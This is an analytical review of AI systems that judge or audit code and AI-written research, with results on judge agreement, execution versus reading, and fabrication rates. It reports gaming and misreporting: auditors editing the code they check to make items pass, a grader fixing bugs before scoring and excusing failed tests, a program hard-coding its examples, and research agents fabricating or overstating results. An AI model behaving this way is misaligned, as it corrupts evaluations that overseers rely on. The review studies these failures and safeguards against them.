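The main measure is the share of requirements on which a judge gives the same verdict as the human consensus. The first row of this table, calculated from the consensus, is the score a judge would get by always answering "unsatisfied".

| Judge | MetaGPT | GPT-Pilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "unsatisfied" | 77.9% | 55.2% | 57.1% |
| Plain model, no trajectory | 84.2% | 65.3% | 60.4% |
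| Agent judge, no trajectory | 88.5% | 83.9% | 90.4% |
| Plain model, with trajectory | 68.9% | 71.9% | 70.8% |
| Agent judge, with trajectory | 92.1% | 86.6% | 90.2% |
| Average human evaluator before the debate | 89.3% | 84.9% | 85.7% |

Without the trajectory, the plain model rejected almost everything. It accepted 11.5% of OpenHands's requirements, while the humans accepted 42.9%, and its agreement was only three points higher than rejecting everything would have given. With the trajectory, it did better on two of the coding agents, but on MetaGPT it did worse than rejecting everything would have. The agent judge did much better than the plain model on GPT-Pilot and OpenHands, with or without the trajectory. When given the trajectory, it agreed with the consensus more often than the average human evaluator did on all three coding agents, although the humans had helped form that consensus.

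The trajectory mattered most for GPT-Pilot. When dependencies between requirements count, human evaluators credited GPT-Pilot with meeting 29.0% of the requirements. The agent judge credited it with 39.9% from the files alone and 30.6% with the trajectory as well. The drop is consistent with some of GPT-Pilot's code looking complete but having failed when GPT-Pilot ran it. However, the researchers collected these trajectories by hand and warn that they are almost never available in practice.

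High agreement on single requirements doesn't carry over to whole tasks. Human evaluators judged that GPT-Pilot completed one of the 55 tasks, but the agent judge passed three, so at least two of those passes were wrong. Tasks have between six and seven requirements on average, so a judge that is right about 86.6% of requirements, with independent errors, would get every requirement in a task right only about 40% of the time. It would be even harder to judge every claim correctly in a research paper with dozens of claims.

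### What each module added, and what the judge cost

Zhuge and colleagues also ran an ablation on OpenHands's projects, adding one module at a time. Agreement was 65.0% with only the ask module. Adding the graph, read and locate modules, which choose and open the right files, raised it in turn to 76.0%, 82.2% and 90.4%.

The retrieve module changed agreement by about one verdict on OpenHands but raised it by almost three percentage points on GPT-Pilot. On GPT-Pilot, cutting off the end of a long trajectory lowered agreement to 82.5%, below the 83.9% that the judge reached without the module. Cutting off the beginning did not lower agreement, probably because the last steps show the final state of the project.

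The team tried three more modules and dropped them all. A search module that fetched matching code snippets lowered agreement to 86.1%, and better search methods did not fix this. The projects had only a few hundred lines of code, so there was little to search, but search might help in larger repositories. A planning module made the collected evidence less consistent. A memory of earlier verdicts also lowered agreement slightly, and the researchers suspect that one wrong verdict led to others. The team picked the best combination of modules on the same 55 tasks that it used to measure the judge's accuracy, so the reported accuracy may be somewhat too high.

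The three humans spent 86.5 hours on marking and debate, which would cost $1,297.50 at the paper's assumed rate of $15 an hour. The agent judge took just under two hours and $30.58 in model fees, about 2.3% of the time and 2.4% of the money. Experts cost more than $15 an hour, so the real cost saving is probably larger. The plain model took 11 minutes but cost almost as much as the agent judge, $29.63, because it did not select what to read.

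These results date from 2024, and the coding agents ran on GPT-4o and finished almost none of the tasks. Agent judges have since been used on research code, and one of them, MechEvalAgent, has been tested without the ability to execute anything, to measure how much it loses. In software engineering, newer studies compare judgements made by reading code with what happens when the code runs.

### Source code that scores well and fails when run

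*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) asked coding agents to build other AI agents, such as one that translates scientific PDFs or one that answers questions about a database. Five models each attempted ten such tasks from scratch in OpenAI's Codex software, producing 50 finished programs.

The researchers scored every program in two ways. First, GPT-5.6 Sol read the source code without running it and marked it out of 100. Then they ran the program on six cases that the builder had never seen. A run scored zero if the program failed to start, ran out of time or produced nothing usable. Otherwise GPT-5.6 Sol graded the output.

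| Builder | Source code, read only | Program, when run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48.6 | 13.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45.2 | 15.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 43.9 | 5.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 43.5 | 19.1 |
| Qwen3.6 | 27.7 | 2.3 |

Reading the source code was enough to identify the weakest builder, Qwen3.6, but little else. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's programs worked best, yet it had the second-lowest source-code score. Excluding Qwen3.6, programs that scored zero when run had an average source-code score of 44.2, compared with 45.8 for the rest. GPT-5.6 Sol's database program had the second-highest source-code score of all 50 programs, at 60, but scored 3.0 when run. Of the 270 runs for which the researchers had an execution record, 157 failed the basic checks, nearly all because the program crashed or timed out.

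The comparison is a slightly unfair test of reading code. Half of the points for source code went to qualities such as safety, maintainability and economical use of resources, so the score was not designed to predict whether a program would run. A reviewer asked only that question might do better. Reading the code could also, in principle, have revealed some of the crashes, because several programs tried to install software into their own folder, although the instructions forbade it and the test environment had locked the folder.

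Running a program can also mislead an auditor if the inputs are the ones used to develop it. Each builder had two example cases to practise on. Eleven programs scored at least 90 points on those examples at the end of development but averaged 9.9 on unseen cases. One of them had the two examples hard-coded. An auditor who reran it on the examples would have confirmed its good score, and only a test with new inputs exposed the problem.

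A program can also finish without an error and still fail to produce what it should, so an auditor has to look at the run's output. In a second group of tasks, the builders had to add features to existing products. One builder's extension of OpenWiki, a tool that writes documentation, passed all the basic checks and reported that it had completed its work, but it left four of its five required categories of output empty in every unseen case.

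### When the test has to fit code it was not written for

Running code is harder when its function names aren't fixed in advance. *RPG* (Luo, Zhang et al., 2025) introduces RepoCraft, a benchmark in which a coding agent receives a description of a well-known Python library, such as scikit-learn or pandas, under a disguised name and has to write the whole library from scratch. Its 1,052 tasks, spread over six libraries, test whether the result works.

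A repository can include a feature that doesn't work, and even the two best agents scored lower on tests than on coverage. Repositories by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, covered 54.2% of the expected functionality but passed 33.9% of the tests. Repositories by ZeroRepo, the researchers' own system, covered 81.5% and passed 69.7%. Coverage and test accuracy are separate measures, so the difference between them is only a rough guide to how much of the code is present but broken.

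A test from scikit-learn can't run unchanged on an agent's imitation of the library, because the agent chose its own files and function names. Someone first has to find the function that does the same job and adapt the test to call it. If they do this wrong, correct code fails the test. An auditor who wants to run a new check on research code has the same problem, since every repository has its own layout.

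When one of ZeroRepo's own tests fails while the system is writing code, the fault may lie in the code, the test or the computing environment. It decides the cause by majority vote and sends only code errors back for repair. An auditor that runs code has to make the same distinction to know when a claim is blocked.

### The case for scoring code without running it

Building a working environment for every repository takes effort, and many tasks lack usable tests. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues at Faros AI, 2026) therefore proposes scoring code changes by reading them, without running them. It adapts a method that other researchers had used to choose the best of several candidate changes.

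For each task, an agent explores the repository as it stood before the change and writes a checklist (a rubric) of about ten yes-or-no criteria. Each criterion has a weight of 1, 2 or 3. The agent works on a copy without version history, so it can't look up the real solution there, and it learns only how many lines that solution changed, which sets the length of the checklist. A second model then receives the task, the criteria and a proposed *patch*, meaning a set of code changes. It has no tools and doesn't see the weights. It marks each criterion as met or not, and the score is

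*S* = Σ *wᵢsᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*

where *wᵢ* is the weight of criterion *i*, and *sᵢ* is 1 if the patch meets it and 0 if not. A patch that meets criteria with weights 3, 3 and 1 and misses one with weight 2 scores 7/9, or 0.78.

Writing a checklist cost about 25 cents for a typical task, and judging a patch about half a cent.

To check the scores against test results, Gerek and colleagues applied the method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real tasks from Python projects, each with tests that a correct patch should pass. Fifteen coding systems had published their patches and test results, so 7,291 patches had both a score and a test result.

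For each task, the researchers calculated how often a patch that passed the tests scored higher than one that failed, counting ties as half. This is the AUC described earlier, where guessing gives 0.5. The average over the 400 tasks that had both kinds of patch was 0.826, so the checklist put roughly one pair in six in the wrong order. It ordered 109 tasks perfectly and did no better than guessing on 35. The researchers had used some of the tasks to tune the prompt that writes the checklists, and leaving those out raised the average to 0.838.

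The scores work better for comparing systems than for judging a single patch. Ranking the 15 systems by the average score of their failing patches gave almost the same order as ranking them by the share of tasks they solved (rank correlation 0.968, where 1 means identical orders). But 645 of the 3,606 failing patches (17.9%) scored at least as high as the average passing patch.

The scores of passing and failing patches overlap most for the strongest systems. Passing patches scored 0.480 higher on average than failing ones for the weakest of the 15 systems, but only 0.062 higher for the strongest. This is partly because strong systems' failing patches are closer to correct. For the strongest system, 29.8% of failing patches passed at least some of the tests they were meant to fix, compared with 3.8% for the weakest. But an auditor needs to tell nearly correct patches from correct ones, and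 this evidence suggests that reading is least reliable for this when the author is most capable.

### What the text-only judge missed

The clearest miss is a patch for astropy, an astronomy library. The patch made the requested change but also inserted a badly indented line elsewhere in the file, so Python could not load the file. The judge still gave the patch 0.943. The defect was visible in the text, and a syntax checker would have caught it without any special environment, but no criterion covered it and the judge did not notice it on its own.

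The judge also gave different verdicts on the same change. One task asked for a new default file-permission setting in Django, a web framework. Four patches made the same effective change and nothing else, but three scored 0.76 and the fourth scored 0.24. Correct patches could score badly too. Of the 500 solutions the projects themselves had adopted, 47 scored below 0.5 on their own checklists.

Some disagreements came from errors in the tests. One Django issue reported a crash when a user entered an impossible year. Nine patches fixed it reasonably and scored 1.0 from the judge, but all nine failed the tests because one test required the exact text "0-0-0", which the issue never mentions. In another case, the tests passed a patch that broke how Django groups results when a programmer asks for a particular order. The judge marked the checklist criterion covering this as unmet, but the patch's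 low score of 0.083 came mostly from other criteria, some of them mistaken. Gerek and colleagues do not estimate how many disagreements come from the judge's errors and how many from the tests'.

Their method has no pass mark, and the researchers treat scores as comparable only between patches judged with the same checklist. Writing a new checklist for the same task changed a patch's score by about 0.11 on average. That much variation is tolerable when ranking fifteen attempts at one task, but an auditor of an AI-written paper usually has one repository and nothing to rank it against. The auditor also has to judge the paper's reported numbers, which a score for how well a patch meets its requirements doesn't directly check.

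## MechEvalAgent: an ablation that takes execution away

MechEvalAgent audits research into how neural networks work internally, and it can run the research code. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai and colleagues (2026) compared its verdicts with those of human experts, then repeated the comparison with two weaker versions. One saw only the final report, and the other saw the whole repository but could not run anything. This kind of experiment, which removes one ability from a system to measure what that ability contributes, is called an *ablation*.

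The field is *mechanistic interpretability*, which looks for the parts of a model that produce a given behaviour. A typical finding is a *circuit*, a small group of components that reproduces the behaviour without the rest of the model. For example, a language model that reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary", and the circuit is the group of components that produces this answer. In the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan, one of the system's designers, gave two reasons for starting with this field. Most of its experiments need only a model and some computing power, and an auditor can test many of its claims directly by switching components off and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

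### A standard set of files

Research agents' outputs vary widely, from a paper-style report to a folder of loose scripts. Bai and colleagues required the same four outputs from every agent: a plan with the hypothesis, method and expected outcomes; the code; a walkthrough explaining how to run it; and a report with the results and conclusions. The agents worked in Jupyter notebooks, which store blocks of code together with their output.

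The plan also records how the hypothesis changed. An earlier post by the same group (Bai, Holtzman and Tan, 2025, in *MechEvalAgent*) points out that human papers usually leave out the detours. An auditor can use these detours to see whether the agent revised its ideas when the evidence went against them.

This format makes a project easier to audit than an ordinary repository because the plan, code and report are always in known places. The judge in *Agent-as-a-Judge* needed separate modules to find the right files.

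### Twenty-three items

Each auditing agent is a Claude Code session that handles one part of a 23-item checklist. The agents mark each item that applies to the project as pass or fail and give a short reason.

| Dimension | Part | Items | Example of an item | Runs code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Consistency | 5 | The conclusions match the recorded results | No |
| Coherence | Instruction following | 4 | The plan pursues the assigned goal | No |
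| Reproducibility | Execution quality | 4 | The code blocks run without error | Yes |
| Reproducibility | Replication | 7 | Repeated results fall within 5% of the originals | Yes |
| Generalizability | | 3 | The finding holds on a new model | Yes |

The coherence part is a static auditor with access to the repository. In one project, a research agent looked for the circuit behind the John-and-Mary task and reported that its evidence "strongly supports" the circuit it had found. In the notebook, the circuit retained −4.2% of the full model's preference for the right name, so it leaned slightly towards the wrong one. The auditor needed only this recorded number to fail the conclusion, which it did.

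Tan describes another case, in which a research agent's "validation" of a circuit only checked whether a component appeared on a list and never tested the component in the model. The check would succeed on every rerun, so an auditor has to read it to see that it validates nothing.

To assess execution quality, the auditor copies the code and runs it block by block. It also judges whether each block computes what the project describes, repeats another block, or contributes nothing to the goal.

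### Replication without the report

For the replication items, a new session of the same model repeats the experiment from the plan and the code. It does not get the report, because an agent that knows the expected answer might copy it or work backwards until its own result matches. A second agent then compares the two sets of results and looks for signs that the first agent relied on outside sources or on memory. Memory is a concern because some of the projects repeat well-known papers that the model may have seen in training.

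Independent evidence supports withholding the report. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) cites SocSci-Repro-Bench, a benchmark that tested agents with and without the PDF of the paper being reproduced. The PDF raised overall accuracy slightly, but when missing materials made a result impossible to reproduce, agents sometimes returned the number printed in the paper. Withholding the report helps less if the notebooks still contain their old output, since the agent can read the expected numbers there.

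Unlike a rerun, a replication lets the agent write its own code wherever the plan leaves room, so it can expose a difference between what the project describes and what its code does. But a mismatch may also come from the agent's own mistake.

Bai and colleagues audited every project three times, and an item passed only if it passed in all three runs. Suppose a single run catches a given flaw 60% of the time and wrongly fails a given sound item 5% of the time. If the runs are independent, the three together catch the flaw 94% of the time (1 − 0.4³) but also fail the sound item 14% of the time (1 − 0.95³). Under a majority vote, the figures would be 65% and 0.7%.

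The strict rule suits this auditor. Bai and colleagues found that Claude Code tended to avoid negative verdicts and to pass an item when the wording left room for doubt.

### Thirty projects, each with one human judge

The test set had thirty projects in three groups of ten. In the first group, a research agent tried to replicate a known result, such as the John-and-Mary circuit. In the second, it worked on an open question, such as how a model represents sarcasm. The third group contained repositories by human researchers. A human expert judged each project using the same checklist and instructions as the auditor, which included reproducing the results and testing whether they generalize.

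The auditor and the human gave the same verdict on 86.4% of the items for replications and 80.5% each for open questions and human-written repositories. A majority vote over the three runs raised overall agreement to 89.4%.

These percentages are less impressive than they look because most items passed. The checklist has 22 applicable items for each agent-written project and 19 for each human-written one, for a total of 630 verdicts, and the humans recorded 87 failures. An auditor that passed everything would therefore have agreed with the humans on about 86% of verdicts, ignoring any items the humans marked as not applicable.

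The failures are more informative. The auditor found 67 of the humans' 87, a recall of 77%, and reported 51 that the humans had not recorded. If all 51 are false alarms, its precision is 57%. If all 51 are real, the projects contain at least 138 failures, of which the auditor found 86% and the humans 63%. (The paper's chart of failures per project implies 68 extra failures, not 51. The auditor failed 19 projects for redundant code, an item on which the humans usually disagreed with it, and the lower count may leave that item out.)

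Bai and colleagues lean towards the favourable reading. The human experts also rated their agreement with the auditor's explanations from 1 to 5, and each item averaged between 4.5 and 5.0. But redundant code averaged 4.6, even though the humans had given the same verdict as the auditor in only 30 to 40% of projects. Perhaps the explanations changed their minds, or perhaps people rate a detailed, well-written explanation highly even when they would have decided differently, so the ratings don't establish how many of the 51 are real.

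The human verdicts are a weak ground truth for other reasons too. The annotators were among the paper's authors, and only one of them judged each project, so the study can't measure how often two humans would have disagreed. It also planted no flaws in the projects. Tan said in his talk that the group did not know how to evaluate a MechEvalAgent.

The time saving is easier to establish, although someone still has to read the auditor's flags and decide which ones matter. The humans averaged 2.2 hours per project: 1.0 hour for a replication, 2.3 hours for an open question and 3.35 hours for a human-written repository. The auditor usually finished an agent-written project in under 30 minutes and a human-written one in about an hour. The agents in Dong and colleagues' conference audit took a similar amount of time, with a median of 40.1 minutes per paper in repeated audits of ten papers.

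### What the auditor lost without execution

In the first ablated version, the auditor had only the final documentation. In the second, it had the plan, the code, the walkthrough and the report, but could not run code. The second version skipped the coherence items because the full system judges those without running code. The table shows how often each version agreed with the humans.

| Dimension | Report only | Repository, no execution | Full system |
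|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 84.7% | Not tested | 89.3% |
| Reproducibility | 26.4% | 57.2% | 80.6% |
| Generalizability | 24.4% | 20.0% | 81.1% |

Averaged over the items each version judged, agreement was about 45% for the report alone, 46% for the repository without execution and 84% for the full system. For reproducibility, reading the repository added 31 points and running code added another 23. The 23-point gain is not a clean comparison, because the full system's figure appears to include four items that neither ablated version judged, such as whether the replicated numbers match the originals.

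Agreement mixes two kinds of error, missed flaws and false alarms. The share of projects that each version failed on each item helps to separate them:

| Item | Report only | Repository, no execution | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code runs without error | 66.7% | 56.7% | 73.3% |
| Code computes what it should | 0.0% | 73.3% | 66.7% |
| No redundant code | 16.7% | 60.0% | 63.3% |
| No irrelevant code | 0.0% | 30.0% | 36.7% |
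| Experiment can be reconstructed from the plan and walkthrough | 60.0% | 30.0% | 0.0% |
| Software environment can be restored | 43.3% | 36.7% | 3.3% |
| Replicated results are stable | 86.7% | 76.7% | 0.0% |
| Finding holds on a new model | 80.0% | 86.7% | 10.0% |
| Finding holds on new data | 83.3% | 90.0% | 3.3% |
| Method works on a similar task | 75.0% | 86.7% | 3.3% |

(The report-only figures for the first four items probably cover only a few projects, since the auditor could judge code only where the documentation quoted some.)

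Some of these items can't be judged without running the code. One requires that replicated results stay stable over several runs, and an auditor that can't run anything has no replicated results. The three generalizability items each require at least one working example on a new model, new data or a similar task. On these four items, the version without execution failed between 77 and 90% of projects, while the full system failed between 0 and 10%. Only about three of the 90 human verdicts on generalizability were fails, so an auditor that fails most projects on those items is bound to disagree with the humans.

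The low agreement on these items is therefore weak evidence about how many flaws a static auditor misses. The auditor could not test them, so the accurate verdict was *blocked*, but the checklist had no such option and the auditor chose "fail". A static auditor that left these items open would have scored far better without finding any more flaws.

By contrast, the failure rates with and without execution differ by at most seven percentage points on the three items that a reader can mostly judge from the code, which are whether it computes what it should, repeats itself or serves no purpose. On one of these items, the version without execution failed more projects. The two versions may have failed different projects, so similar rates don't prove that they found the same flaws, but there is no sign that removing execution caused a large loss.

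Running the code helped most clearly on the first item. The full system found errors in 22 of the 30 projects, five more than the version that only read. Many such errors are harmless, though, because the agents often correct them in a later notebook block, as when an early block fails on a wrong table shape.

In the conference audit by Dong and colleagues, an agent records separately whether the code ran, what problems the agent found and whether the output matches the paper, so untestable items are not forced into "fail". A second agent then decides whether the authors need to do anything. Of 85 checks in which the code produced no new output, 68 led to no request, often because the authors had already declared that the data were private or the run was too long. Three of the 48 successful checks led to a request.

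They also found that an auditor flags more problems when it has less information. When they withheld the authors' declarations about what the code could reproduce, the share of results the agent marked as needing action rose from 58.1% to 71.8%. The ablated versions of MechEvalAgent show the same tendency more strongly.

### Which findings needed a run

Bai and colleagues describe several of the auditor's findings in detail, and these are better evidence about execution than the agreement figures. The clearest case is a project on how a model completes acronyms, such as "CEO" after "Chief Executive Officer". The research agent evaluated its circuit with a *logit correlation*, which measures how closely one set of a model's raw output scores follows another, and reported 0.66. The replicating agent got 0.72 in all three audits. The difference is 9% of the reported value, which exceeds the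 5% tolerance.

The research agent had calculated the correlation on only the first 20 examples and had not mentioned this in its report. The replicating agent followed the written instructions and used the whole dataset. Rerunning the original code unchanged would presumably have reproduced the 0.66. A careful reader could have noticed `examples[:20]` in the code but could not have known how much it changed the result.

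The auditor was right that the reported number came from an undisclosed subset. That is a flaw in the method, but it doesn't undermine the circuit, which did slightly better on the full data, at 0.72. If the first result is an ordinary correlation over 20 independent examples, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.31 to 0.85, so the two results are compatible.

In the second case, the auditor corrected a human. A project on how a model represents uncertainty switched to a different model, GPT-2 Medium, and the human judge objected that the agent had not justified the change. The auditor found a condition in the code that makes the switch only if the first model fails to load. Bai and colleagues count the auditor's assessment as more accurate, and it is right about the cause. But finding the condition only requires reading the code, so the case shows the value of reading code rather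 than running it. The human also had a point, since the checklist requires the project to explain its design choices and a line of code is a poor substitute for an explanation.

The auditor missed the third flaw. A project on multilingual instructions reported a support value of +0.13 for one neuron as the average over the full task, but a human noticed that it came from the translation part alone. Most of the unsupported numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found were also misattributed. A rerun would print +0.13 again, so an auditor must check which data the value summarizes. MechEvalAgent had access to everything it needed for that check.

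The auditor's other published findings also needed little or no execution:

| Project | Problem | Enough to reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| John-and-Mary circuit | "Strongly supports" a circuit that retains −4.2% of the effect | Recorded output |
| Unanswerable questions | Removing the circuit did only 0.73 times as much damage as removing random components | Reported results |
| Erasing a concept from a model | No code for two of the reported experiments | Paper and list of files |
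| How models track beliefs | One notebook is damaged and will not open | Opening the file |

Of these seven examples, only the acronym flaw needed an experiment to establish its size. The paper chose the examples to illustrate various points, so one in seven is not an estimate of how often flaws need execution. Still, if the auditor's extra findings came mainly from execution, I would expect the showcase examples to rely on it more.

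### Probes with a new model or new data

The generalizability items are the system's version of a probe. The auditor reads the repository, picks another model, new data or a related task, and checks whether the finding holds there. It has up to three attempts to find something suitable. For instance, if a project claims that certain components detect sarcasm in one model, the auditor might look for components with the same role in another model.

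The test was easy to pass. Each item needs only one example of success, and projects received only five failing verdicts out of 90, even under the strict three-run rule. If the auditor responds to a negative result by trying a different model, three attempts make the test easier still. A false finding with a 25% chance of passing each attempt by luck would pass at least one of three about 58% of the time (1 − 0.75³).

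Some probes also tested a weaker claim than the one in the project. Models differ in size, so a component in one has no exact counterpart in another, and the auditor sometimes checked only whether the early layers of the new model played a similar general role. The human experts considered this insufficient. All the failures came from human-written repositories, whose demonstration code often fits only one kind of model, so a failure may come from that code and have little to do with the finding. Bai and colleagues warn that a pass does not guarantee that results transfer to other models.

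Some of the disagreement behind the 81.1% agreement figure was about definitions. One item applies only if the project proposes a new method, and for replications the auditor and the humans agreed on it only 30% of the time, because they differed on what counts as new. In the earlier post, Bai, Holtzman and Tan wrote that the component that designed these tests "often misses the point". Tan added that human reviewers also disagree about what it means for a study to generalize. It could mean that the method works on other tasks, that the result holds in other models, or that the general idea carries over. Someone has to decide which of these the paper claims before an auditor can test it well.

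### Auditors that edit the code they check

An agent that can run code can usually change it too. In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the source files to make an item pass, although its instructions forbade edits. When told to copy the code and rerun it exactly, it sometimes ran only selected functions or altered the copy without mentioning it.

Suppose the evaluation script in the blood-sample example crashes because it looks for a file under an old name. An auditor that corrects the name and reruns the script learns that it prints 81.0%, which is useful. But if the auditor then reports only that the code ran, readers won't know that the delivered version was broken. If it keeps adjusting the script until the output is 84.5%, it has used its own code to confirm a wrong number. A static auditor can misread a file, but it can't produce this kind of false evidence.

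Agents other than Claude Code have the same problem. *The Verification Horizon* (Wang, Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used an agent based on the Qwen-Plus model to grade whole programs that other models had written from a specification. The grader sometimes inflated scores by fixing bugs before grading, running the tests that came with the program instead of writing its own, or excusing a failed test by arguing that the program's behaviour was acceptable. An earlier version often read the code without running anything, even though it could.

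Bai and colleagues responded with stricter instructions, which they say nearly solved the problem, though the auditor still sometimes made changes. The results in *The Verification Horizon* suggest some limits to this approach. The researchers compared the grader's scores with the results of each project's original tests on 104 tasks, with up to four candidate programs per task. They revised the instructions several times:

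| Change to the instructions | Grader picked the best program | Rank agreement with the tests (Kendall's τ) |
|---|---|---|
| Version 2: test the whole program | 63.9% | 0.420 |
| Version 3: stay in the role of grader | 62.4% | 0.440 |
| Version 4: read only the code needed | 67.4% | 0.473 |
| Version 5: long lists of forbidden commands | 59.6% | 0.471 |

Kendall's τ is 1 if the grader ranks every pair of programs as the tests do and 0 if it does no better than chance. Telling the grader to stay in its role, which included not editing the code, slightly improved one measure and slightly worsened the other. Adding long lists of prohibitions left τ almost unchanged but made the grader noticeably worse at picking the best program. The researchers think that too many rules overwhelm the model. They tested a weaker model than the best available, and some runs produced no usable report, so differences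 of a few points may be noise.

Other countermeasures don't depend on the auditor following instructions. In the conference audit, Dong and colleagues have the agent work on a copy so that the submitted code stays unchanged. The system numbers each attempt to run something and stores the command, the raw output and any code changes without overwriting earlier attempts. A separate agent checks the first agent's conclusions, and the system saves both assessments, so a reviewer can see which agent changed what. The auditor can then base the verdict on the first attempt with the delivered code and list any later repair separately. For the blood-sample script, the record would show a crash, then a corrected file name, then a result of 81.0%.

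A simple program can also compare the files before and after the audit to catch edits the auditor doesn't report. Preventing edits to the original, for example by giving the auditor read-only access, is a stronger safeguard.

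## FabScore: reading first, running what remains

MechEvalAgent runs the code of every project it audits. FabScore, which Chen and colleagues built to check the numbers in AI-written papers, runs code only for claims it can't settle by reading. A coding agent works in four stages: it extracts the claims, analyses the files, runs code for the claims still open, and assigns verdicts. Because reading comes first, the results give some idea of how much execution adds once an auditor has read the whole repository.

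### From a paper to a list of verdicts

The agent starts by listing the paper's numerical results. It takes every value in the tables with its row and column, then every figure, then any number in the results section's text that isn't in the tables. A typical entry is "Table 1, Baseline, KL Divergence: 0.354". It skips settings such as the batch size, and statements without a number, such as "our method performs better". It also skips the abstract and the conclusions, so FabScore doesn't check whether the paper's argument follows from its numbers.

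Next, the agent compares each claim with the code, the data and the records of past runs, without running anything. If the paper names one model and the code loads another, the agent flags the claim. If a saved results file contains the reported value and the code matches the paper, the agent marks the claim as verified. To verify a figure, the agent must find the data behind the plot, not just a saved image. The agent flags a claim only when visible code or files contradict the paper, so missing code doesn't count as evidence of fabrication. If the agent can't settle a claim by reading but the repository has a script that could test it, the agent passes the claim on for execution.

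Each remaining claim gets its own session. The agent finds the relevant script, runs the smallest command that could settle the claim, and compares the output with the paper. If an intermediate file is missing, the agent first tries to regenerate it with the repository's own code. It may not edit the source files, and it saves new output in a separate folder. The instructions set no tolerance, so the agent decides how closely the output must match the paper.

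FabScore also lets the agent settle a claim in the execution stage without running anything, if a file in the repository or the output of an earlier session already provides the evidence. This saves a lot of computing time because many claims depend on the same script. However, a claim that has gone through this stage may not have been checked by running code.

Every claim ends with one of six verdicts:

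- *Verified*: the code, the saved files or a run supports the claim.
- *Data fabrication*: the code uses different data from the data the paper describes.
- *Experiment fabrication*: the code carries out a different procedure from the one in the paper.
- *Result fabrication*: the data and procedure match the paper, but the reported number doesn't match the actual output.
- *No code files*: the repository has no code for the claim.
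- *Insufficient evidence*: some relevant code or files exist, but not enough to decide.

Chen and colleagues group the last two as "unverifiable", which corresponds to *blocked*.

A claim can have several faults at once. Suppose a paper reports an accuracy on real patient records, but the code generates artificial records and scores them with the wrong formula, and the log shows a different number from the paper. FabScore labels just the fault that comes earliest in the workflow, which runs from data to experiment to result. This claim therefore counts only as a data fabrication. As a result, the number of result fabrications is lower than the number of claims with a wrong result.

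FabScore would probably catch two of the four flaws in the blood-sample paper. The agent can see in the plotting script that the 93.0% was typed in, which is an experiment fabrication. It can find the wrong table value, a result fabrication, by checking the log or, if no log survives, by rerunning the code. The gain that appears with only one seed would probably pass as verified, because FabScore's instructions include reruns but no probes. The 88.0% from leaky feature selection would also pass unless the agent noticed the order of the steps while reading.

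### What counts as fabrication

Chen and colleagues use "fabrication" for any mismatch between the paper and the code, or between the reported and the actual results, whether intentional or not. This is broader than the ordinary meaning of inventing a result. For example, reporting the score of run 4 as the score of run 5 is a result fabrication, even if the cause was a mix-up between two files.

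Alfaqeeh and colleagues use "fabricated" more narrowly, for numbers the agent never produced. When their annotators couldn't find a number anywhere in an agent's files, they recorded it as "not found" rather than fabricated, since the agent may have computed the value without saving it. By that standard, many of FabScore's result fabrications would count as misattributed numbers.

The two studies also differ on how often agents fake part of an experiment. In FabScore's results, simulated or hard-coded values account for about a third of all flags. Alfaqeeh and colleagues re-analysed an AI judge's verdicts on 135 papers from another benchmark and found that papers almost never failed its criteria for hard-coded values and similar cheating. The agents in that benchmark were mostly 2026 models, while many papers in FabScore's sample came from older systems. This may explain the difference, though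 the two studies also used different judges.

### Results on 144 papers

Chen and colleagues collected papers with available code from four sources. Thirty papers came from each of three automated research systems, The AI Scientist (2024), MLR-Agent (2025) and FARS (2026). The other 54 came from Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers with an AI system as the main author, though people could also contribute. The conference had accepted half of those 54 and rejected the other half.

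The 144 papers contained 6,978 claims. FabScore verified 50.0% of them, classified 28.8% as unverifiable and flagged 21.2% as fabricated. Experiment fabrications made up 16.8% of all claims, result fabrications 3.0% and data fabrications 1.4%.

| Source | Claims | Verified | Unverifiable | Fabricated | Papers with at least one fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist | 1,271 | 82.5% | 3.6% | 13.9% | 43.3% |
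| MLR-Agent | 530 | 41.7% | 7.4% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| Agents4Science, accepted | 2,438 | 19.8% | 68.5% | 11.7% | 59.3% |
| Agents4Science, rejected | 1,387 | 30.0% | 16.5% | 53.6% | 81.5% |
| FARS | 1,352 | 97.9% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 10.0% |

The overall figures depend heavily on this mix. The AI Scientist and FARS supplied fewer than four in ten claims but about two-thirds of the verified ones. The fabricated share also looks low where FabScore could check few claims. Accepted Agents4Science papers have a fabricated share of 11.7%, lower than The AI Scientist's, but FabScore reached no conclusion on 68.5% of their claims. Among the claims it settled, 37% were fabricated, compared with 14% for The AI Scientist. The settled claims may differ from the rest, so 37% is not an estimate for the unsettled ones.

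Fabrications also cluster in particular papers. All of MLR-Agent's roughly 270 flagged claims come from 15 of its 30 papers. That is 18 per affected paper, about as many claims as an average MLR-Agent paper contains. If a script generates artificial data at the start, every number computed from those data is a fabrication, so one shortcut can produce dozens of flags. The study's 1,479 flags therefore represent far fewer separate faults.

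Chen and colleagues suggest that FARS did well because of better models and a more elaborate design, and that The AI Scientist avoided data fabrication because it starts from fixed datasets and existing code. But the sources also differ in age, subject and human involvement, and the study can't separate these factors. Fabrications appeared in 22 of 27 rejected conference papers and 16 of 27 accepted ones, but a difference of six papers could be due to chance.

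People have also checked FARS papers. In *FARS*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave volunteer reviewers each paper's code, logs and raw output. The reviewers flagged integrity problems in 39 of 140 papers (27.9%), whereas FabScore found fabrications in 3 of 30 (10%). This is only weak evidence that FabScore misses problems, because the samples differ and the reviewers also looked for invented citations, exaggerated novelty and flawed experimental designs, which FabScore doesn't assess. With only 30 papers, FabScore's 10% is also compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 27%.

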